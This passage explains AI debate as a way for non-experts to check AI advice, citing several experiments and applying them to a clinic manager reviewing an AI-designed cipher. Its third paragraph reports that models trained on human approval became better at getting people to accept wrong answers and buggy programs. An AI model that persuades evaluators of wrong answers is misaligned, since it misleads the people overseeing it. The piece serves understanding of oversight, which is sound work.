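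People can judge advice more accurately when they hear two opposing advisers than when they hear only one. In a 2023 experiment, Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read. These judges were right 74 percent of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and 84 percent of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

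In both of those experiments, the judges lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the story. The clinic manager has the whole design but lacks the skill to understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate clearly helped judges who were missing a text. On mathematics, programming and similar questions, where the judges had all the information, debate was not reliably better than having them answer alone.

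Training can also make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, the usual way of making chatbots helpful, and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent on questions about long texts and from 30 to 48 percent on programming problems, even though people could run their own tests on the programs. The programs were no more correct after training, but more of the wrong ones passed the simple tests that people tried.

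An AI that designed the clinic's cipher and is then asked whether it's safe is in the same position as the single expert arguing one side. The manager can get the opposing case without running a debate. In a separate session, the manager can ask a different model to argue that the clinic should reject the design, without mentioning who made it. The specialist can then start with whatever problems that model finds.
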